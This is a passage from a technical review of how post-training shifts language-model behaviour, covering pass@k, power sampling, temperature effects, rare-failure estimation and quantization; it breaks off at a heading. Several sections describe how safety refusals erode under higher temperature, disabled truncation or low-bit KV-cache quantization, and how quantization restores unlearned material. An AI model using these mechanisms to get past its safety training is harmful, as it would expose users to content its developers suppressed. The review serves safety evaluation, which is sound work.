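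Rare tokens that contradict a confident prediction differ from other rare tokens, but training on them also moves the model far from its starting point. The distance moved and the number of confident conflicts may therefore be two measures of the same damage. To separate them, researchers would have to train models to the same KL divergence with different numbers of confident conflicts. They would also have to start from true base models, because the language models in all three studies had already been post-trained.

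This matters for alignment because a refusal can be a confident conflict. If a model is about to comply with a harmful request and is nearly certain of its first word, weighting by entropy would preserve the behaviour the developer wants to remove. Diao and colleagues similarly warn that their method is unsuitable for training meant to override what the model believes, and that it can preserve confident mistakes. A developer may have to accept some of these conflicts, but can limit them to the few tokens that decide the behaviour.

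### Counting what a model can solve

The second worry is whether training can make a model good at something the base model couldn't do. Researchers have argued about this mostly for RLVR, using a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

> pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each in 2% of its attempts. After training, the model solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second.

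| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 28% | 99% |
| Trained | 30% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is far more reliable on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base model solves more problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern in real models. When models had many attempts at each problem (large k), base models caught up with their RLVR-trained versions and often overtook them. The base models could already sample the trained models' lines of reasoning, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed during training. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning.

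*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pattern on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, using Qwen3 base models trained directly with GRPO. The mixed model in the table took each token from the base model, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top tokens differed. At those positions it used the trained model's top token.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
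|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The trained models had lost their lead by 256 attempts, and the mixed models did best at that point. This suggests that training had taught the network useful choices and had separately made its answers less varied. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the mixed version's lead over the trained version was statistically significant, but its lead over the base version fell just short of significance.

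High values of k also overstate the ability of a model that guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A correct final answer on the 200th attempt is therefore weak evidence that the model can solve the problem.

### Adding ability with a little help

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, disputes the idea that RLVR can't go beyond the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes *ProRL* as finding that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues also cite work that finds more benefit from RLVR when the scoring covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

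Their own experiment concerns problems a model never solves, which give RLVR nothing to reward. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems just within the model's reach and just beyond it. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 10 problems of each kind. They trained the weaker model on these 20 solutions with SFT, continued with GRPO, and ran the whole cycle three times.

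Across five models and three benchmarks, ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, while the version with worked solutions raised it by 9.8 points. The starting models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. After the guided training, they solved 226 of these at least once, but no longer solved 38 problems they had solved before.

The results behind the average for ordinary RLVR vary widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 23.3% to 36.7% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's pass@256 on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 competition problems, from 73.6% to 55.4%. Some starting scores also look too low. Qwen3-8B solved 20% of MATH-500 on its first attempt, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish an answer or format it as expected.

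Even so, the result fits how sampling works, since a few off-policy examples can make a solution likely enough to appear in the model's own samples. At least on these tests, moving away from the starting distribution in this way added ability instead of destroying it.

### Drawing reasoning out of a base model by sampling

If RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, better sampling from the base model should achieve the same results without training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales the results to add up to 1. They used α = 4, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

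Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which adjusts only the next token's probabilities. Suppose the base model can give four two-token answers. One starts with A and has a probability of 0.4. The other three start with B and have a probability of 0.2 each, so B is the more likely first token, at 0.6. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 raises the probability of B to 84%. The corresponding power distribution instead gives 84% to A, because A leads to the most likely whole answer. So even a method that selects only for answers that are likely under the base model may have to choose a less likely token along the way.

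Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a standard technique, Metropolis-Hastings. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, goes back to a random earlier position and rewrites everything after it. The sampler then chooses randomly between the old and new versions, with odds that depend on how probable each is. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. On MATH-500, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

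The table shows accuracy on a single final answer. HumanEval tests programming and GPQA tests science. The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
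| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming. Its answers also stayed varied on MATH-500, where it matched the base model's score at high k. Low temperature alone accounted for most of the improvement in every row, which suggests that ordinary sampling greatly understates what these base models can do.

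Later work has made power sampling faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a faster sampler that matched or beat the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and *Scalable Power Sampling* reports matching or exceeding GRPO while running more than ten times faster than the original sampler. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few positions where the base model is uncertain. RLVR and chat training also make many of their changes at such positions. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* reports that base models can match RL-trained ones by sampling at several temperatures, because they solve different problems at different temperatures.

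Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tested it on AIME 2024 and 2025 using Karan and Du's settings, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Always the top token | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 16.7% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
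| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 20.8% | 23.3% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

In three pairs of models, power sampling recovered only 18 to 27% of GRPO's gains, even on MATH-500. The sampler may just work poorly on long answers, since the share of AIME answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. But these results count against the claim that sharpening explains everything RLVR does.

Copying the trained model's habits didn't reproduce its skill either. Making Qwen3-4B's base version start its answers with "Alright", as the trained version did, raised its AIME accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from GRPO. Forcing it to write "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, although the trained model wrote "Wait" almost six times per answer. Training seems to teach the model, among other things, when to stop and check.

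### What small models can't settle

These pass@k and power-sampling experiments mostly used open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Post-trained frontier systems solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so the experiments don't establish a limit on what training can achieve. None of the experiments measured whether the base model had an appreciable chance of producing such solutions, and 256 attempts would be too few to tell. If a base model finds a proof once in a million attempts, its pass@256 is about 0.03%, so it would almost certainly fail all 256 attempts and the problem would be counted as out of reach.

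A high pass@256 would be weak evidence that a model is safe. A model that refuses a dangerous request in only one attempt out of 256 is unsafe, even though that one refusal shows it is able to refuse. Safety depends on how reliably the model behaves well on each attempt, and RLVR's gains in pass@1 show that training can improve reliability even when it doesn't widen the range of problems a model can solve.

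## Sampling settings and the prediction of rare failures

A model's reliability on each attempt depends partly on the sampler, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Developers and users can change the sampler's settings without changing the network. If aligned behaviour were brittle because it relied on tokens the base model considered unlikely, changing these settings would be the easiest way to break it.

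### Temperature and truncation

Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, so it also divides the log-odds between any two tokens by T. Raising T above 1 moves the odds towards even, and lowering it below 1 favours the likelier token further. As T approaches zero, the sampler always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy sampling.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. *Top-p* keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p. *Min-p* keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Lp-Reg filters out noise the same way. If the top token has a probability of 0.88 and twelve others have 0.01 each, top-p at 0.9 keeps the top token and two others, while min-p at 0.1 keeps only the top token.

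Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020). They found that always choosing likely text made the models of the time repeat themselves, while sampling from the full distribution made them incoherent. They blamed the incoherence on the tail, where thousands of tokens each have a tiny and badly estimated probability. If 2% of the probability at each position is on nonsense, an answer of 100 tokens has an 87% chance of containing some.

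A base model is trained on too little text to learn whether a token has a one in a million or a one in a hundred million chance of appearing in a given context. A probability that low is therefore weak evidence about how rarely people would write the token there.

### One suppressed behaviour at four temperatures

Suppose a trained model has two options after a harmful request, refusing with probability 0.999 and complying with probability 0.001. For an option with probability p, the probability at temperature T is

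> p^(1/T) / ( p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T) )

| Temperature | Probability of complying |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 divides the log-odds of compliance by 1.5, from −6.9 to −4.6, which makes compliance about ten times as likely. The base model's probability doesn't affect this result, because the sampler uses only the gap between the trained model's two logits. That gap is the same here whether the base model refused half the time or once in 10,000 attempts.

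The base probability affects how likely a behaviour is after training, because at a given β the same reward gap shifts every behaviour's log-odds equally. A shift of 11.4 nats takes a refusal from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.9, and would take one that started at 0.2 to 0.99996. At a temperature of 1.5, the model that started at 0.0001 complies 19% of the time, and the one that started at 0.2 complies about 0.1% of the time. The behaviour that started lower is more fragile here because training left it with a smaller logit margin, which a developer can measure in the trained model.

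High temperatures are riskier with real vocabularies than in the two-option case. If the remaining 0.001 is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens rather than placed on one, a temperature of 1.5 raises their combined probability to 9%. The risk also grows with repeated choices. A model that faces the two-option choice 100 times in a long task has a 10% chance of failing at least once at temperature 1 and a 63% chance at 1.5.

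Top-p sampling at 0.9 would eliminate compliance at this position, because refusal alone has a probability above 0.9. But truncation keeps the most likely behaviour, whether good or bad. If training had raised the probability of refusal only from 0.0001 to 0.05, the same setting would eliminate refusal. Anyone who runs an open model can also turn truncation off.

### Why aligned models react less to these settings

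In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how many plausible next tokens a model has. Their *branching factor* is e raised to the average entropy per token, so a model that always chose evenly among four tokens would score 4. They compared base and aligned Llama models on tasks such as story writing, news writing and exam questions, sampling 50 answers per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9.

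Alignment usually cut the branching factor two- to fivefold, and sometimes about tenfold at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. When a single token has nearly all the probability, a moderate change in temperature or truncation seldom changes which token the sampler picks. The table shows accuracy on science and mathematics questions at the default setting (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) and the loosest setting tested (temperature 1, no truncation).

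| Model | Default | Loosest | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

The paper describes the drop in aligned models as typically below 10%, but the small Instruct model lost nearly 20%, slightly more than the large base model. Alignment reduced sensitivity within each pair, but size also mattered.

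Yang, Li and Holtzman infer that alignment mostly steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", which lead into narrow continuations the base model already has. They tested this with Fei and colleagues' nudging method, in which a small aligned model supplies some of the words, using Llama-3-70B as the base model. Most of the small model's words came early, and the base model's branching factor then fell.

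They also separated the effect of alignment from the narrowing that happens anyway as a model conditions on its own text. When they replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and aligned models. Unexpected environment feedback in a simulated agent task also raised the branching factor, though less in heavily aligned models. An aligned model's narrowness therefore depends on its context and may weaken when something surprising happens.

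The nudging result fits the view that alignment selects from existing behaviour, at least after the opening, but it doesn't show that the opening itself was likely. The branching factor also gives almost no information about rare failures, because the entropies exclude the tokens that top-p removed. A model that refuses with probability 0.95 and one that refuses with probability 0.9999999 both have a branching factor of exactly 1 at that position.

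### What a test of a thousand samples misses

Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 uses. A test of 1,000 samples has a 99% chance of finding no failures, yet a million uses will produce about ten. If the test finds none, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is 300 times the true rate. The tester would need about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

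Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed how much small tests can miss. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (wording designed to get around safety training), and used a judge model to classify the answers as harmful or harmless.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
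|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors could inflate the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer. The figure for Olmo-3 suggests a lower error rate, at least on that model's answers, but some of the rarest "failures" may still be judge errors.

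### Importance sampling

Testers can find rare failures faster by sampling from a different model, called the *proposal*, that fails more often. They then correct for the difference by giving each output y a weight:

> estimated failure rate = average over samples from the proposal of [ target(y) / proposal(y) ] × (1 if y is a failure, otherwise 0)

Suppose the target model fails with probability 0.00001 and the proposal with probability 0.1. In 1,000 samples, the target model would probably produce no failures, while the proposal would produce about 100. If the proposal makes every kind of failure 10,000 times as likely, each failure has a weight of 0.0001, and the estimated failure probability is 100 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 0.00001.

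The method can go wrong when the proposal fails to make one kind of failure more common. Suppose half of the target's failures are leaked passwords and half are deleted files, and the proposal makes only the leaks more common. About 199 out of 200 tests with 1,000 samples will contain no deletions and give an estimate around half the true rate. The remaining test will contain one deletion with a weight of 1, and its estimate will be about 100 times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a developer who runs one test will probably get a falsely reassuring figure.

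Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this idea on networks with one to four layers. The networks always chose their top token, so the rarity came from random inputs and not from the sampler. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times to estimate how often it would choose a particular token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers checked the estimates against 4.3 billion ordinary samples.

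Importance sampling did best. *Activation extrapolation* fits a distribution to the network's internal activity or logits and calculates how much of that distribution would produce the token. It did better than ordinary sampling, and Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because it needs no example of the failure. Searching for an example is hopeless if, for instance, a model fails only on inputs with a particular cryptographic hash.

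### Estimating harmful answers

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They built each proposal model by *steering*, which adds a vector to the network's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. The proposal model can also generate only the first few tokens, after which the target model generates the rest. The probabilities of the later tokens then cancel, so the importance weight depends only on the first few tokens.

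Small differences in probability at each token multiply over a long answer, so an unmodified base model would often be a bad proposal distribution, even if it produces the harmful behaviour all the time.

The steered proposals matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability around one in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights, examples of harmful answers and a trustworthy judge. The researchers tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

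The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. Phi-4's estimated probability of helping with a request about spreading xenophobia rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rephrasing. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be very wrong for another prompt that means the same thing.

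### Reaching one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, with a KL penalty for departing from the original, and used the copy as the proposal distribution. The penalty increased when a few outputs began to dominate the importance weights.

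Most of their events were the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation. This let them check very small probabilities, because the model computes the token's probability at every position, even when the sampler doesn't choose it. Adding up those probabilities in each sample until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over ordinary samples, estimates the true rate without waiting for the event.

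For events on GPT-2 Small with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the method used over 800 times less compute than ordinary sampling, even counting the compute used to train the proposal. For more common events, the compute used for training outweighed the savings. The table shows four events in which GPT-2 Small had to produce three given words in order within ten tokens. The target was an estimate within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95% of runs.

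| Probability of the event | Ordinary samples needed | Samples needed after training the proposal | Compute saved, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | None (59 times more compute) |
| 0.00003 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 times |
| 0.0000058 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 times |
| 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

The savings are impressive, but the models had only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and none of the events was a realistic safety failure. A factor of ten in either direction is also a loose standard, though it may be enough to decide whether a risk needs attention.

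*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines why methods sometimes assign zero probability to the rarest events. In the small networks that Wu and Hilton had used, importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rare token. Parulekar and Liu instead searched the network's internal activity and split each rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. Their method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer checking for a catastrophe may reasonably prefer a method that errs in that direction.

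### Forecasting across many prompts

Deployment adds uncertainty about what users will ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated each test prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, then extended the trend among the ten riskiest prompts to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Using 900 prompts, they predicted the highest probability among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts.

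These forecasts can change with the prompts used in the test, and they assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because sampling full answers took too much compute. Better estimates for single prompts, such as those from importance sampling, could replace that shortcut.

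Outsiders usually can't see the weights of commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used only prompts and responses to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce excessively long outputs. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts were token sequences generated from another model's vocabulary, so the results compare models under artificial conditions and don't give failure rates for real users.

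### Lowering what training no longer samples

Even if developers know about a rare failure, ordinary reinforcement learning may hardly reduce its frequency, because the model seldom produces the failure during training and so is seldom penalized for it.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, trained a second model to find such outputs. Its target distribution is

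> target(y) ∝ current model(y) × exp( −β × r(y) )

This is the RLHF solution with the reward's sign reversed and β multiplying the reward instead of dividing it. The second model therefore learns to produce outputs that are bad but still relatively likely under the current model. Training penalizes those outputs while continuing ordinary reinforcement learning on the current model's own samples.

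In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact total probability of a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly, then almost stopped reducing it. The new method, RePULSe, reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues then trained models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad outputs, as scored by a reward model. Each RePULSe training step takes about twice as much computation, so they gave it half as many updates in the comparison.

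RePULSe's advantage depended on the other methods having little left to gain from more training. With weaker KL penalties, models take longer to converge, and RePULSe fell far behind standard methods that had twice as many passes through the data. Bad outputs may also be harder to find in a larger model that produces very few of them at the start. RePULSe penalizes improbable outputs, for which the squeezing effect is strongest, so developers would need to check which outputs gain the removed probability. They would also have to keep the second model secure, since it learns to produce the outputs they want to prevent.

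### Which tail is harder to forecast

If training has raised the probability of a good behaviour on a given prompt from 0.0001 to 0.99, a few hundred samples will show that the behaviour is common and roughly how often it fails. The low starting probability does not affect this estimate. Failures that training has left in the tail of the distribution are harder to measure, because they may be too rare to see in testing but common enough to happen in use.

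The base model can help testers predict rare failures. If refusal was unlikely before training, compliance is an obvious failure to look for afterwards, and testers can build a proposal distribution that produces it more often. They have much less guidance when a failure was rare both before and after training, like the silences that Cohen and colleagues' agent learned to exploit. Nearly all of these estimation methods need someone to specify the failure in advance, and a low estimate for one kind of failure is not evidence that a kind nobody thought of is also rare.

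None of these studies compares behaviour that training raised from a low probability with behaviour that was already likely in the base model, when both have the same probability after training. On a fixed prompt, changing the temperature at the relevant token should affect both equally. Their probabilities could still differ in how much they vary between prompts, and the rewording results show that this variation can be very large.

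## What quantization does to trained-in behaviour

Unlike a change in temperature, quantization alters the network itself. It stores the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in 8, 4 or even 2 bits each instead of the usual 16, so that the model needs less memory. If a quantized model kept its knowledge but stopped refusing requests it was trained to refuse, that would suggest that post-training is easier to undo than pretraining.

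### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method rounds every weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. With N bits, the spacing is

> step = largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. A weight of zero would have to change by 12.5 to round to a different value at 4 bits, but only by about 0.8 at 8 bits.

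Rounding can erase small updates. On a grid of 0.01, a base weight of 0.412 and a tuned weight of 0.414 both become 0.41, so the training has no effect on that weight. If training had moved it to 0.416, it would become 0.42. When weights are spread evenly between grid points, an update of 0.002 moves one weight in five across a rounding boundary. Each of those changes by 0.01 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 0.002.

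In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that rounding errors disproportionately damage the small weight changes that encode post-training. In a pilot with 8-bit numbers, they chose the rounding to preserve the direction of those changes and recovered a trained-in style that standard quantization had lost.

Rounding errors also act as noise on the logits, which can flip close choices. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 has a logit margin of 0.2, while a choice between 0.99 and 0.01 has a margin of 4.6. If the noise in the margin follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

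> probability of a flip = Φ( −margin / σ )

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. With σ = 1, the close choice flips 42% of the time and the confident one about twice in a million.

Quantization can make a model's choice of token less reliable without changing which token is most likely. *ReQAT* (2026) reports that quantization shifts probability from the top token to the alternatives, even where the model was confident. This resembles a small rise in temperature, so a model that samples its tokens will make rare errors more often.

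### Close choices flip first

Measurements support the margin account. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined the effect of 4-bit quantization on two diffusion language models, which fill in several tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. When a token that flipped was paired with one that didn't, the flipped token had the smaller margin before quantization in 98.7% of pairs for one model and 93.9% for the other. About half of the tokens with a margin below 0.1 flipped.

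*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 in ordinary reasoning models between the original model's entropy at a position and how far quantization moved its predictions there. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied a small network that picks among options. Only 4% of items from the network's own family of tasks had margins below 1, compared with 59% of items in unfamiliar public test sets. That difference explained much of why the same compression changed more decisions on the public sets.

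When quantization flips a close choice, the model picks the runner-up, which is usually an error it already made occasionally. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) found this pattern in AI agents that call software tools. The quantized agents' errors correlated at 0.97 with those of the originals, and only 0.18% were of a new kind. Gemma-4, for example, already tended to invent plausible tools that didn't exist, and did so more often after quantization. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about what quantization will break by measuring how the full-precision model fails.

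Training can also widen margins directly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) did this to protect models from a related source of noise, the tiny arithmetic differences that arise when a server batches requests. Token flips fell by 35%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and some model families didn't benefit.

### Refusals lost through the cache

As a model generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at every layer to avoid recomputing them. This *KV cache* can take up more memory than anything else in a long conversation, so developers quantize it too. Quantizing only the cache leaves the trained weights unchanged, so any lost behaviour must be due to noise rather than to weight updates lost to rounding.

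*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Its main measure was the share of a model's original refusals that turned into compliance. The table shows results for six of the models on one set of harmful requests.

| Model | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 79.6% |
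| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 47.1% |

Qwen's refusals began to collapse at 6 bits, while Gemma's held until 2 bits. Most models were fine at 4 bits, but no precision below 8 bits was safe for every model.

Xu and colleagues stress that the usual quality check can miss the problem. Developers mostly monitor *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The damage to Qwen was easy to detect from its perplexity, which rose 1,803-fold at 6 bits. That damage went far beyond alignment, as Qwen's score for following simple instructions also fell from 69.5% to 16.8%.

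At 2 bits, Yi-9B lost the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. It complied with 55% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, but it also refused 85% of safe requests, up from 2%. This doesn't look like a return to the base model either, since base models seldom refuse anything.

### Why some models keep their refusals

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to where each model represents refusal. Each key or value vector has many dimensions, called channels, and a few have a far wider range than the others. If all channels share one grid, the widest channel determines the step size. Suppose its values span 150 units. A 4-bit grid then has 15 steps of 10 units each, so a channel whose values span only 5 units is rounded to one or two values and loses nearly all its information. With its own grid, that channel would have steps of 0.33 units.

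In Gemma, the channels that matter for refusal appear to be narrow. Giving each group of 64 channels its own grid cut the loss at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%. The same remedy hardly helped Qwen, where those channels partly overlap with the wide ones. Keeping the first two of Qwen's 28 layers at 16 bits reduced its loss at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9%. Qwen's refusal training was intact, but noise in a small part of the network had been enough to disable it.

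For all nine main models, the researchers' diagnostic predicted which remedy would reduce the losses, but it was less accurate about the size of the reduction. In a test of a 2-bit method with finer grids, DeepSeek had the second-highest score of eight models but recovered only 22% of its lost refusals. The researchers also say that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to noise than the network's representations overall. They derive that figure by assuming that refusal depends on directions carrying a hundredth to a thousandth of the average signal.

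Xu and colleagues model refusal as a score that has to stay above a threshold. If a model's scores on different harmful requests all clear the threshold by about the same margin, the refusals fail together once the quantization noise reaches that size. This would explain why Gemma went from losing under 1% of its refusals to losing 92% when the cache was stored with one fewer bit. A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests reduced Mistral-7B's loss at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%, as one would expect if the instruction widened the margins. At 2 bits, however, the same prompt made four of the nine models worse.

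### Unlearned material that comes back

The best evidence for vanishing updates comes from *unlearning*, which trains a model to stop reproducing particular material, such as private data or copyrighted books. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that lower the probability of the unwanted text directly or treat it as the rejected answer in a variant of DPO. Most also include a constraint that protects the model's other abilities. Models trained with such a constraint retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before 4-bit quantization, and 83% after it.

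The table shows how well models answered questions about news articles they should have forgotten, on a scale from 0 to 100. GA directly lowers the text's probability, and NPO is the DPO variant. Each method has two versions. One protects the model's other abilities by further training on material to be kept, and the other uses a KL penalty.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
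| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| GA with further training | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| GA with KL penalty | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| NPO with further training | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |

Quantizing to 8 bits had almost no effect on unlearning. At 4 bits, every unlearned model scored nearly as high as the original model did at 4 bits. More sophisticated 4-bit methods gave almost the same results as simple rounding.

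Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small updates. Unlearning typically uses a learning rate of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B, so most weights round to the same value as before unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) give the same explanation. It fits the difference between 8-bit and 4-bit quantization but is incomplete. If weights are spread evenly between grid points, the few that cross a rounding boundary should preserve the average update, so it isn't obvious why so little of the update's effect remains.

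Larger updates survive quantization better. When Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained only the parts of the network most involved in the unwanted knowledge, one model's score for reciting the Harry Potter books after 4-bit quantization fell from 75.6 to 16.4. In another case, the same treatment severely reduced the model's scores for truthfulness and factual knowledge. *KUDA* (2026) describes a newer method whose unlearning largely survives both 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, although the 4-bit model loses some general ability.

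### Mixed results for safety training

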